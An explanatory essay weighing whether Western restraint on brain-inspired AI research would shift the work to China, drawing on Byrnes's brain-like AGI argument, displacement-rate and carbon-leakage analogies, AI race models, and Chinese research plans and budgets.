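# Would Western Restraint on Brain-Inspired AI Research Move the Work to China?

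## Brain-inspired AI and the case for holding back research on it

Brain-inspired AI is artificial intelligence whose design borrows from how brains work. It is part of NeuroAI, the wider field that combines neuroscience and AI, with results from each used in the other. The two subjects started out close together and have since grown apart. Sussillo (2026), in *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, describes this history and where the two might still meet.

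Some people who work on AI safety want part of the research on brain-inspired AI to slow down or its results to stay unpublished. They think it could reveal how the brain learns, and that many groups could then build a general AI before anyone knows how to make one safe. A common reply is that if the United States and Europe slowed down, the work would move to China, whose government has backed the merging of AI and brain science since 2016. Judging that reply requires knowing which research is at issue and what holding it back would involve.

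### Three levels of brain-inspired AI

The Chinese term for brain-inspired AI, 类脑智能, is about as broad as the English one. *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes three levels of meaning.

In the loosest sense of the term, all AI is brain-inspired, because it tries to reproduce on a machine the intelligence found in brains. An ordinary artificial neural network, for example, has layers of simple units joined by weighted connections, which are roughly analogous to neurons and synapses. This definition is useless for deciding what to restrain because it covers every chatbot.

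"Weak" brain-inspired AI aims to reproduce a particular human skill, such as reasoning about causes. A program that can pick out an object from its background qualifies, however it works internally. Hannas and colleagues call the inspiration at this level a metaphor, because the program doesn't have to use the same algorithm as the brain.

"Strong" brain-inspired AI does require it. Researchers write mathematical descriptions of what neurons compute and run them on a computer to reproduce the behavior. Hannas and colleagues quote Andreas Tolias, then at Baylor College of Medicine, whose stated goal was to learn the "canonical algorithms" of circuits in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, and build the next generation of neural networks from them. They also expect two technologies to form part of any solution: spiking neural networks, whose units communicate by brief pulses over time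 as neurons do, and neuromorphic chips, whose layout imitates nervous tissue. (The label has nothing to do with "strong AI", an older name for human-level machine intelligence, although some researchers think that the one requires the other.)

The restraint debate concerns only part of the strong level. A low-power chip that runs a spiking network inside a camera is strong brain-inspired AI, but it hardly matters to the argument. A paper that explained how the cortex learns would matter a great deal, even if the research were aimed only at epilepsy.

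### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes has made the fullest version of the argument. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, Liron introduces him as a physicist by training who now does safety research at the Astera Institute. Byrnes studies brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that runs learning algorithms similar to the brain's, whether its builders copied them or discovered them independently. He treats it as a danger to prepare for, much as a seismologist treats earthquakes.

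1. The brain learns from little data and on little power, about 25 watts by the CSET report's figure. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them invented one. Large language models, by contrast, get most of their ability from imitating human text, or so Byrnes believes. At least one learning algorithm therefore exists that is far more economical than those in use.
2. Somebody may find it. Byrnes holds that the cortex runs more or less the same learning algorithm throughout, and the design of the whole brain has to fit into a genome of some 25,000 genes that also specifies the rest of the body. The algorithm should then be compact enough for a small group to work out. His guess in 2025 was "probably 5 to 25 years", with the warning that nobody knows.
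3. Once known, it would be cheap to use. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level system at human speed, and could even train it from scratch. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then do so, and rules that work by watching large data centers would miss nearly all of them.
4. Safety work may not be ready. A learning algorithm does not settle what the learner wants. In the brain, Byrnes assigns that job to the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep structures that he thinks generate the reward signals behind hunger, pain and compassion. No one knows how to build a counterpart that would leave an AI caring about people. He expects two years at most between the new approach looking irrelevant and its becoming superhuman, so the safety work has to come first, and a later discovery leaves more time for it.

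The brain's efficiency is a fact, but the hardware estimate is a guess, and there are understandable reasons to doubt it. A human brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses. At one byte each, they would fill 100 terabytes, several thousand times the memory of a gaming card. Byrnes's estimate requires most of that detail to be unnecessary, which may be true but can't be shown until the algorithm is known. Still, the argument holds even if the estimate is far too low, because a great many companies and every major government could afford equipment costing a thousand times as much as a gaming card.

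The more serious doubt is whether the discovery matters. Dozens of theories of the cortex contradict one another, and Hannas and colleagues expected in 2020 that researchers would reproduce its features slowly and piecemeal. Byrnes himself estimates that more than 95 percent of the people working on AI safety and governance treat language models as being on a continuous path to superhuman AI. If they are right, general AI will arrive without cortex research, and delaying that research would achieve very little. Some of his critics also suspect that language models and the cortex already do roughly the same thing, building a predictive model of the world, and that much of the secret is therefore known. Byrnes disagrees but concedes that he could be wrong, and he wants people to plan for both cases.

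### What Byrnes recommends, and a harder line

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes (2023) wants neuroscientists to reverse-engineer the hypothalamus and brainstem first, especially how they give rise to human social instincts. The cortex should follow "later rather than sooner", ideally after a very long gap. He complains that the field does the opposite, because almost all the best researchers with a knack for algorithms study the cortex and the brain's other learning systems.

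He also supports connectomics, the mapping of how neurons connect, which a blanket suspicion of brain research would include. Wiring data from the cortex mostly records what one brain has learned, and gives only indirect evidence of how it learned. The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, contain hundreds of idiosyncratic circuits, and researchers have charted few of them except where a disease gave them reason to, as obesity did for hunger circuits. More maps would therefore help safety more than they would help anyone trying to build a general AI. This is an example of differential technological development, which Nielsen (2024) describes in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* as holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that make us safer. Nielsen traces the term to a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom.

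Byrnes sets an example on publishing more than he proposes a rule. He has said that he will discuss the detailed workings of the cortical algorithm as little as he can, and that he cannot slow the rest of the field. He has urged at least one prominent researcher, Dileep George, to work on the motivations of a brain-inspired AI before its learning algorithm. He thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate small experiments and the papers reporting them that he calls the subject a waste of time, even if such regulation were a good idea.

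*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful* objects more strongly to a related project. A whole brain emulation would be a program that behaves as a human being does, over both short and long periods. Many people in AI safety, including Byrnes, would like to see one before other general AI because it would start out with human values. The objection is that partial emulations would come first. Having anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of the necessary knowledge would give AI developers some of what makes humans capable, without what makes them decent. On this view, secrecy would not help much, because a project is unlikely to finish without leaks.

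The same essay answers the objection that others will do the work anyway by arguing that a talented group that joins in can still get further than its rivals would have, and that its results can still end up in the wrong hands. But it concedes that if another group had already worked out the dangerous algorithms, an emulation project could add little to the danger, and racing to finish one might be worth trying. So even this essay's case for restraint depends on how far along the rivals are.

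### The case for doing the research

The opposing view is that AI developers know too little about the brain. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, argue that existing brain maps omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality, and that those circuits could offer clues for designing safer reward functions. They think today's usual method, which trains a model toward answers that people rate highly, shapes its outward behavior but not its internal drives.

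Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, which builds partly on Byrnes's work, starts from a similar idea. It describes modern AI as a combination of architectures, learning rules and the training signals that define success for a system. It argues that AI researchers have largely mastered the first two, but that neuroscience can still offer surprises about the training signals.

The people just mentioned disagree less than their opposing labels suggest, since all of them want more research on the brain's reward systems. They disagree about whether the cortex uses learning rules that AI still lacks and that are worth withholding. If AI's learning rules are already good enough, withholding the brain's version protects nobody, and neuroscience can improve safety with little added risk. If Byrnes is right about the cortex, it matters a great deal whether researchers understand the reward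 systems first, and tools for reading circuits deep in the brain pose a problem because most of them will also read the cortex.

Medicine makes the line even harder to draw. Hannas and colleagues describe brain-computer interfaces, devices that pick up the brain's electrical signals and can turn them into commands. Their main medical purpose is to restore movement and sensation to people with damaged nervous systems. Engineers cannot build good interfaces without studying how the cortex encodes information. Recovery from a stroke depends in part on the cortex relearning what it has lost, so even research on the learning algorithm itself could help patients. A funder could decline to pay for engineering cortical algorithms into AI with little harm to medicine, but it would do more harm by also declining to fund the underlying biology.

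### Who pays for it in the West

The National Institutes of Health is the largest public funder of brain research in the United States. Its BRAIN Initiative pays for tools that record and map neural activity, though the agency's support for such work has recently fallen. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, has funded work closer to the strong level. Its MICrONS program mapped a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex in the hope of improving machine learning. The European Union funded the Human Brain Project, and philanthropies such as the Simons Foundation, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the Allen Institute support basic research on neural circuits. Few of these grants are labeled by whether they bring the cortical algorithm nearer, so an official who wanted to cut only the worrying research would have to review them one at a time.

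Private investment is less ambiguous. Flourish, a startup developing AI models inspired by the human brain, raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Bezos supplied about a fifth, and the other investors included Alphabet's venture arm GV, Lux Capital and Catalio. One of the company's neuroscientists has spoken of collecting data to find the brain's "core algorithm", the discovery Byrnes would like to come late. Flapping Airplanes raised $1 billion in October 2026 to train AI with less data and computing power, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*. That aim does not make its research brain-inspired, but it shows how much investors will pay for the kind of efficiency the brain has. If public grants were cut, both companies could carry on,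 and perhaps hire the scientists who lost their grants.

### Forms of restraint, and what displacement means

"Holding back" can mean restraint on funding, publication or collaboration, and these may have different effects abroad. Restraint on funding means that agencies or foundations stop paying for some line of research. Less of it is done at home, and trained people become available to other employers, some of them foreign. Restraint on publication lets the work continue but withholds the results. It reduces spillover, the help that one side's published research gives to the other's. This could matter for China in particular, since Hannas and colleagues list an unrivaled ability to absorb foreign advances among its advantages. Restraint on collaboration ends joint projects, student exchanges and data sharing with Chinese laboratories. Papers still appear, which lets many findings cross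 the border anyway, but Western scientists lose one of their better ways of seeing what their Chinese colleagues are doing. Any of these restraints is unilateral if the other side has made no matching promise.

Displacement is the extra work done elsewhere because one side held back. China already does brain-inspired AI research. Hannas and colleagues judged the effort genuine in 2020, though they saw no sign of an imminent breakthrough to general AI. People tend to confuse this existing work with displacement, but it does not show that China would do more if the West stopped.

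Suppose that Western laboratories run 100 projects and Chinese laboratories run 60, and that the West then drops 40. If China still runs 60, its share of the total rises from under two-fifths to a half, but displacement is zero. If the Western cut leads China to add 10 projects, displacement is 10, a quarter of what the West gave up. If China would have added those 10 anyway, displacement is zero, even though the project counts are the same as in the previous case. The Chinese total could even fall if Chinese projects depended on Western papers that no longer appear.

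If the West stopped its research and none of the work moved to China, Chinese researchers might well still find the algorithm first. But the world would probably find it later than if both sides had kept working, which would provide the extra time Byrnes is asking for.

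## Models of what a rival does when one side holds back

How far a Western cut would reduce the world's research depends on the displacement rate, which is the extra work done elsewhere divided by the work given up:

*net reduction = work given up × (1 − displacement rate)*

If the West drops 40 projects and China adds 10 in response, the replacement rate is 25 percent and the net reduction is 30 projects. At 100 percent, China replaces everything the West gave up, and the cut changes only who does the work. Above 100 percent, the world ends up with more research than before. At a negative rate, China cuts back too, so the total falls by more than the West's own cut. People who say "if we don't, China will" seldom give a rate, but if they mean that restraint would not delay the research, their claim requires a rate close to 100 percent.

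### What raises and lowers the rate

The rate is higher when there is a prize for being first. If whoever first finds the cortex's learning algorithm gains a large commercial or military lead, a Western cut improves China's odds of gaining that lead and may make a bigger Chinese program look worth its cost. Researchers who lose their Western grants also raise the rate, because Chinese institutes can then hire them for less.

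Lost spillovers lower the rate by an amount that depends on how heavily Chinese laboratories rely on Western papers, which could be estimated from publication data. American restraint also lowers the rate if officials in Beijing fund the research mainly because they fear an American breakthrough, since it removes part of their reason. A fixed budget holds the rate near zero while it lasts, because a ministry that has already allocated its money can't respond to a foreign cut until the next round.

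Some of these forces take longer to act than others. Hiring takes months, while a thinner foreign literature might not hurt the rival for years, so the rate one year after a cut could be quite different from the rate after ten.

### Carbon leakage, where economists have estimated the same ratio

When a group of countries limits its carbon emissions, factories may move abroad or lose business to foreign competitors, which raises emissions outside the group. Economists call this carbon leakage and measure it as the rise in emissions outside the group divided by the fall inside it. The displacement rate is the same ratio, counted in research projects instead of tons of carbon.

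Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, collected 310 estimates from 25 modeling studies. Without tariffs on carbon-heavy imports, leakage typically ranged from 5 to 25 percent, with a mean of 14. Leakage could in theory exceed 100 percent if foreign factories are dirtier than the ones they replace, but the estimates were far below that. A later review by Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, found a much wider spread, from about −8 to 90 percent, with a mean of 27. Leakage was lower where the limits covered more of the world's emissions. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate by Paroussos and colleagues (2015) that leakage through competition between firms would fall from 28 percent to 3 percent if China joined the European Union's effort.

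Those figures come from simulations, and studies of actual limits have mostly found less leakage. Eskander and Fankhauser (2021) found no evidence that two decades of national climate laws had increased leakage, and thought the long-run rate in high-income countries might even be negative. Chen and colleagues pooled the better studies and found no significant effect on international trade, but they also found that regulated firms moved investment elsewhere. This happened even in China's pilot trading schemes, where the carbon price averaged about $5 a ton. One reason for the weak effect on trade is that governments gave vulnerable industries generous free permits, so these results may be a poor guide to a policy that imposed heavy costs on firms. Caron (2022) reviewed both kinds of evidence and found no clear conclusion about how large leakage is likely to be.

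Several of the mechanisms have counterparts in scientific research. Carbon limits reduce demand for fossil fuel, which lowers its world price and lets other countries burn more, much as a funding cut makes scientists cheaper to hire. Leakage can also occur within a country. In the Chinese pilots, regulated firms shifted emissions to unregulated sister firms, and in one simulation of California's scheme, leakage was 45 percent, much of it through electricity trade with other states. A cut in American public grants might likewise send more work to American startups than to China.

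The comparison is limited because the rewards differ. A foreign cement maker earns the market price for each ton, whereas the first laboratory to explain cortical learning might gain something that the second can't. The carbon figures are therefore a good reason not to assume a rate of 100 percent, but they don't show what the rate would be for brain-inspired AI.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the West has a 4 percent chance each year of discovering the brain's learning algorithm, and China has a 2 percent chance. The chance that either discovers it in a given year is about 6 percent, so the mean wait is 1/0.06, or 16.7 years, and China is first in a third of cases. The West then halves its effort, and its yearly chance falls to 2 percent.

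| What China does | China's yearly chance | Displacement rate | Mean wait | China first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Western cut | 2% | n/a | 16.7 years | 33% |
| Does not react | 2% | 0% | 25 years | 50% |
| Replaces half the lost work | 3% | 50% | 20 years | 60% |
| Replaces all of it | 4% | 100% | 16.7 years | 67% |
| Slows down for lack of spillovers | 1.5% | −25% | 28.6 years | 43% |

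Restraint gains time in three of the four responses, but it makes China more likely to be first in all four, even the one where Chinese research slows down. China's chance of being first would stay at 33 percent only if its yearly chance of success also fell by half, to 1 percent.

That rise in China's share is less serious than it can sound, because most of it lies more than ten years away, in cases where the West would otherwise have made the discovery earlier. If China does not react, the chance that it is first within ten years rises by only about one and a half points, from roughly 15 percent. The chance that anybody makes the discovery in that time falls from about 45 percent to about 33.

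Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a Chinese discovery would be than a Western one. Suppose it is ten percentage points more likely to end in disaster. If China doesn't react, its share rises by 17 points, which adds 1.7 points to the risk of disaster, and safety researchers gain 8.3 years. To break even, their work would have to reduce the risk by 0.2 points a year. If China replaces half the lost work, the added risk is 2.7 points and the researchers gain only 3.3 years, so they would have to reduce the risk four times as much each year. If China replaces all of it, the risk rises and the researchers gain no time.

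The example also suggests that the wish to be first might not increase displacement much. Going from 2 to 3 percent a year improves China's odds of winning by 9.5 points against the full Western effort and by 10 points against half of it, so Western restraint barely strengthens the incentive. If the West quit, China would be sure to win anyway, and the extra effort would only make it win sooner.

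All these results assume that the yearly chances are constant and independent, and neither is quite right. The chances should rise as knowledge accumulates, and progress in one country raises the odds in the other because laboratories read one another's papers. The example also assumes that halving the effort halves the chance. If the West dropped only its least promising projects, it would gain much less time.

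### Racing to the Precipice

The worked example leaves out how careful each side is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which carelessness helps a team win. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

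A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team gains by changing its own choice, and they do so for three states of knowledge:

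- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team picks *s* = *μ*/(*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it picks *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1).
- If everyone knows everything, the leading team picks *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the team in second place.

In each case *s* can't exceed 1. The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster for some sample values.

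| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *μ* | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team without that knowledge has to choose a level of safety that makes sense on average, while a team that knows it is barely ahead will drop its precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the risk, and reducing the enmity between them always lowers it.

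In the model, Western restraint could raise or lower the risk. When all sides know each other's progress, the leader's safety is proportional to its lead, so a slowdown that only let China catch up would make the last stretch of the race more dangerous. Ending joint projects would leave each side knowing less about the other, which reduces the risk in this model, although Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) later qualified the result on information in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, countries that learn about each other may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder.

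More basically, the 2013 model doesn't include displacement. Capabilities are fixed, so no team hires more people when a rival holds back, and none learns from another's papers. Teams also can't stop. In the model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival, which leaves out people who think that human extinction would be much worse than a Chinese victory.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), removes the last two restrictions. In its model, two states each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. A state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. Pausing removes a state's own risk but slows it down. If the winner takes everything and the technology is fairly predictable, the paper's formulas imply that two equal states will both hold to a pause once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad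 as winning is good. Pausing while the other side races makes sense only once a catastrophe is almost nine times as bad. With twice as much uncertainty about the technology, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Research on the cortex is hard to predict, so the lower figures may be the better guide.

In the same model, a rival may race when the leader pauses, as critics of unilateral restraint fear. Suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. If a catastrophe is between about 1 and 3.7 times as bad as winning is good, the leader does best to pause whatever the rival does, and the rival does best to race. Racing against a paused leader raises the rival's chance of winning from 10 percent to 33 percent, so it may race even if it cares about avoiding catastrophe. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, is more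 encouraging about rivals that are weak or only moderately hostile. In that model, such rivals don't use a risky technology unless they catch up with the leader.

### "If we don't, China will"

People made this argument about research long before they made it about China. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that when someone proposes defunding a risky field, scientists reply that somebody will develop any feasible technology and that "funding cuts will not stop progress", though he seems to reject this view himself. Roussel and colleagues quote a recent version from the American Enterprise Institute, which argued that a unilateral moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and cited Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion. That plan is good evidence that Chinese firms are pressing ahead, but not that they would spend more if American firms stopped.

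In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published by the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2022) questions whether competition over AI is an arms race. In her model of an ordinary arms race, a side loses 1 unit by building weapons and takes 10 units from the other side if it builds alone, so building is always the better choice. In a second game, building is certain to destroy everyone, so neither side should build. In an intermediate game, there is a 50 percent chance of doom if anybody builds, and each side's best move is to copy the other.

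With her payoffs, the game is still an arms race if the chance of doom is below 45 percent, and nobody should build if it is above 90 percent. She reports that the median AI researcher puts the risk of human extinction at 5 to 10 percent, which would make it an arms race. However, her payoffs make extinction no worse than losing to the rival. If extinction is ten times worse, building alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 8 percent.

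In Grace's game, once the rival builds, joining in is the better choice at any risk below 90 percent, even with extinction ten times worse, because a second builder adds nothing to the danger. That assumption fits research badly, because a second laboratory looking for the cortical algorithm makes an early discovery more likely, even if the first would have found it eventually. The game therefore probably exaggerates the reasons to join in on brain-inspired AI.

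Grace uses a second model to answer people who are sure that the rival will race. Each side divides its effort between safety and capability, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. The rival puts everything into capability. Grace assumes that unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and that the rival's values are somewhat worse than one's own. Even so, the best policy in the model is to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, because this brings the eventual winner halfway to full safety. Byrnes wants the brain's reward systems explained first, which would fit this policy well if the results are published.

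Grace reports friends' objection that the other side may not use the safety work. This is a strong objection, because if none of the work carries over, the policy simply hands victory to a careless rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a similar problem. In its simulation, when the leader restrains itself while the follower races, the world's risk of catastrophe rises even though the leader is less likely to cause one. Both countries gain when they pause together, which is an argument for making restraint conditional on the other side's.

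Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing persuades the other side that it must race too, so believing in a race could help cause one. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, because rivals can steal its models or sabotage its data centers. Without that dominance, racing while the rival holds back is no better than both sides holding back. But under their own payoffs, a country still does better to race if its rival is racing, and they take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race.

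Grace also points out that "we" need not mean the United States. If only fear of China keeps Washington from accepting limits, Beijing is in a good position to propose them. She adds that countries with quite different cultures have held back from valuable technologies, including nuclear power and geoengineering, out of caution. Those examples support her argument less well for brain research, because a reactor is hard to hide and frightens people who live near it, whereas a study of learning in the cortex looks like ordinary medicine, and few voters in any country would want to stop it. Grace also quotes Byrnes's warning that pushing for regulation would turn AI researchers against the people asking for it.

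Grace's last reply is that even a couple of years' delay would be worthwhile, because safety research continues and public opinion and relations between governments can change. One counterargument, which applies especially to Byrnes's scenario, is that computers would keep improving during the delay, so more people could afford to run the algorithm once somebody found it. But Byrnes already believes that a gaming card would be enough to run it. If he is right, cheaper computers would add little to the danger, and safety researchers would benefit most from the extra time.

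## What Chinese plans and budgets commit the state to

Knowing what the Chinese government already planned to do helps in judging how China might respond to a Western cut. The government publishes its research plans, which have included brain-inspired AI since 2016, although the field's rank among state priorities has changed.

### From a brain atlas to a national project

The Chinese state made brain science a priority before it took up AI. In 2006 the State Council, China's cabinet, listed "brain science and cognition" among its eight main topics for basic research. The earliest ministry-level notice about AI that Hannas and colleagues found dates from July 2015, and it treated AI as a component of commercial products.

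Between those dates the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), the top state research body, began moving from brain science toward AI. In 2012 its Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai started an atlas of the brain's functional connections, with a ten-year budget of 600 million yuan (about $84 million). CAS expanded the project in 2015 and added "brain-inspired artificial intelligence" to its name. The scientists in charge called it the first project in the world to combine the two fields in practice.

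Outside experts were less impressed. Christof Koch of the Allen Institute told Hannas and colleagues in 2020 that the project had "netted only modest new scientific insights". David Markowitz, who managed the MICrONS program, told them that, as far as anyone knew, China's functional mapping relied entirely on functional MRI. This method tracks blood flow through patches of tissue that each hold many thousands of neurons, so it can show which regions work together but is poorly suited to studying how neurons learn.

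The State Council's July 2016 science plan for the rest of the decade listed "brain science and brain-inspired research" fourth among the major projects. The plan mentioned AI but did not list it as a major project. That November, the State Council put AI fifth among 21 projects for emerging industries and asked for neuromorphic chips that companies could sell.

The government had already approved the 15-year China Brain Project that March. Its design is called "one body, two wings" (一体两翼). The body is research on how the brain produces cognition. One wing is the diagnosis and treatment of brain disease, and the other is brain-inspired computing and brain-computer interfaces. Pu Muming, who directs the Shanghai institute, later wrote that the government had approved funding for the project as one of its major science projects for 2030. The design does not cleanly separate the research that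 worries Byrnes from the rest, because a discovery about cortical learning would belong to the body, which serves both medicine and AI.

The State Council's AI plan of July 2017 aimed for China to lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. Hannas and colleagues class two of its eight areas of basic theory as brain-related. One is brain-inspired computing, including brain-like perception, learning and memory. The other is hybrid intelligence, which is mostly about people and machines working together and only partly about brains. They also count 27 uses of the word "brain" in the plan, but a word count is as likely to reflect how popular a term is as how much funding the field gets.

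The National Natural Science Foundation of China is the main source of money for individual scientists. In August 2017 it invited proposals for 25 AI projects in ten research areas. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) describes most of these projects as brain-related. But only two of the ten areas mention the brain, and some of the others, such as reading comprehension in Chinese, would fit into any country's AI program.

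In January 2018 the foundation gave AI its own funding category, with seven divisions. One of them, "cognitive and neuroscience-inspired AI", has nine funding codes. The code for models of attention, learning and memory covers work close to the research that Byrnes would like done last. The codes for neuromorphic chips and brain-computer interfaces matter much less to his argument.

### The plans for 2026 to 2030

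The National People's Congress approved the current five-year plan on March 12, 2026, and Xinhua, the state news agency, released the full text the next day. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that it is the first such plan since today's kind of AI became popular, and the first since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips. The chip restrictions may give Beijing its own reason to want AI that learns with less computing, whatever Western neuroscientists do.

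China's 15th Five-Year Plan still includes brain-inspired research, as the fifth of eight entries in a box on frontier technologies. Most of the entry concerns cognition and disease, but it ends with a promise to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". The quotation is from *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform.

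The original phrase in the bilingual *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* is 类脑通用智能系统. The word 通用 is part of the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, but it can also mean "general-purpose", as in a tool with many uses. Chinese nouns also don't mark the plural, and the bilingual version has "systems" where EUCLERA has "system". Officials may therefore mean a single machine with human-level abilities or a range of more modest ones.

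AI is now the first entry in the same box. The entry covers chips, software, model design and research on making models' decisions interpretable, and it doesn't mention the brain. Ten years earlier, the list of major projects included brain-inspired research but not AI. The goal for brain-inspired research has since grown from "computing" to "general intelligence", but mainstream AI has overtaken it in the plans.

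The plan's chapter on industry lists brain-computer interfaces and embodied intelligence (AI that controls a robot or another physical body) among its future industries, but not brain-inspired AI. It treats brain-computer interfaces as medical products for diagnosing and treating brain disease, rehabilitating movement and monitoring health. For robots, it calls for models that combine a "cerebrum" and a "cerebellum". Chinese engineers use "cerebrum" for the software that plans a task and "cerebellum" for the software that controls the movements, so these models are brain-inspired AI only in the weak sense.

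CAS made a similar choice in its plan, announced on September 28, 2026. According to Inside BCI (2026), a trade publication, brain-computer interfaces are one of the academy's six priority fields, alongside AI, computer chips, nuclear fusion, quantum technology and the life sciences. CAS left the list open-ended, and brain-inspired research could find money under AI or life sciences. But CAS began the atlas and put brain-inspired AI in its title, and it now singles out brain-computer interfaces, the field that has patients. By March 2025, a team from its Shanghai center had placed an implant in a man's skull, and after a few weeks of training he could play Chinese chess by thought. CAS has published no budget or milestones for its work on interfaces.

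China remains involved in the research that concerns Byrnes even as it moves toward brain-computer interfaces, because good interfaces depend on studies of the cortex. But a program that has to deliver medical products will probably spend more on electrodes and clinical trials than on theories of learning.

### Institutes and their budgets

Hannas and colleagues counted 30 Chinese institutes whose main work is brain-inspired AI, brain mapping or brain-computer interfaces. Most of the best known are in Beijing and Shanghai. The researchers found budgets for only a few, and the largest are for the following projects.

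| Project | Location | Announced budget |
|---|---|---|
| CAS brain atlas (2012) | Shanghai | 600 million yuan over ten years |
| HUST-Suzhou Institute for Brainsmatics (2016) | Suzhou | 450 million yuan over five years |
| Chinese Institute for Brain Research (2018) | Beijing | 400 million yuan a year at full capacity |
| G60 Brain Intelligence Innovation Park (2018) | Shanghai | $1.5 billion, then a second phase of $2.85 billion by the end of 2022 |

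The G60 park, which Pu's center set up, has a much larger budget than the others, and its first phase alone is about 18 times the budget of the atlas. Hannas and Chang describe this as money for brain-inspired AI research, but the park's stated purpose is to develop discoveries and turn them into products, and its budget probably includes land, buildings and support for companies. The second sum was also a target for future spending when Shanghai's science committee gave it in 2020, so the two figures added together don't measure China's investment in the science.

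The city of Beijing set up the Chinese Institute for Brain Research to coordinate brain research at local universities and other bodies, including the army's Academy of Military Science. The institute planned to spend 184 million yuan on its first five or six research groups, or more than 30 million yuan each. Also in Beijing, the CAS Institute of Automation opened a center for brain-inspired intelligence in 2015. One of its groups helped produce an atlas that divides the human brain into 246 regions. Tsinghua University has had a center for brain-inspired computing since 2014, which works on chips and on theories of how neurons encode information.

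Wuhan has one of the stronger programs outside the two main cities. Huazhong University of Science and Technology, in Wuhan, founded the institute in Suzhou and gave it a staff of 120. Its researchers slice and photograph whole brains finely enough to trace individual neurons and blood vessels, which is much closer to the level of circuits than the MRI maps are. One of their stated aims is to promote brain-inspired AI. Wuhan should also benefit from the newest plans, because CAS has made it one of four "strategic pivots" for its research and the national plan supports a regional science center there.

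A national laboratory for brain-inspired intelligence opened in Hefei in 2017 with Microsoft Research Asia among its founders, alongside Baidu and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. A Western policy that covered only public grants would not have affected Microsoft's role.

Hannas and colleagues also list 12 institutes in other parts of the country, nine of which date from 2017 or later. These may show that the national plans led provinces to start new work, but some could equally be existing groups that took a fashionable name because money had become available for it. The atlas project was renamed in 2015, and a Beijing human-computer interaction laboratory that Hannas and colleagues include in their history of the field began in 1999 under another name. The number of institutes is therefore a more reliable sign of where the state wants research to go than of how much research has changed.

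Hannas and colleagues also use the founding dates to argue that China built up brain research before AI. The 30 institutes date from 2013 on average, compared with 2017 for new AI colleges and research institutes. But the records for the AI group begin in 2015, so its average could not have been earlier than that. Hannas and colleagues admit that the comparison is imperfect. The order in which the state plans appeared is better evidence for their point.

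### Why nobody has a total

Hannas and colleagues concluded that they could not work out what China spends on this research from the available data. The National Natural Science Foundation publishes figures by subdivision for its general program and some minor types of grant, but not for the larger types. Online searches find only some of the projects under the code for neuroscience-inspired AI, and many of those are ordinary AI. Other relevant projects receive funding under different disciplines.

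Besides the foundation, ministries, CAS, provinces, cities and companies fund research, as do foreign donors such as those behind the McGovern Institutes for brain research in Beijing and Shenzhen. Research costs less in China, so converting yuan into dollars at the market rate understates the effort.

Hannas and colleagues think the biggest omission is what China gains from technology developed elsewhere, writing that "a dollar spent on R&D abroad is a dollar spent for China". That can't be literally true, since no laboratory absorbs everything its rivals learn. But if it is even partly true, a cut in Western research would also reduce the resources available to Chinese scientists. Beijing would have to spend more just to keep its research at the same level, and an observer who looked only at budgets would mistake that extra spending for work displaced from the West.

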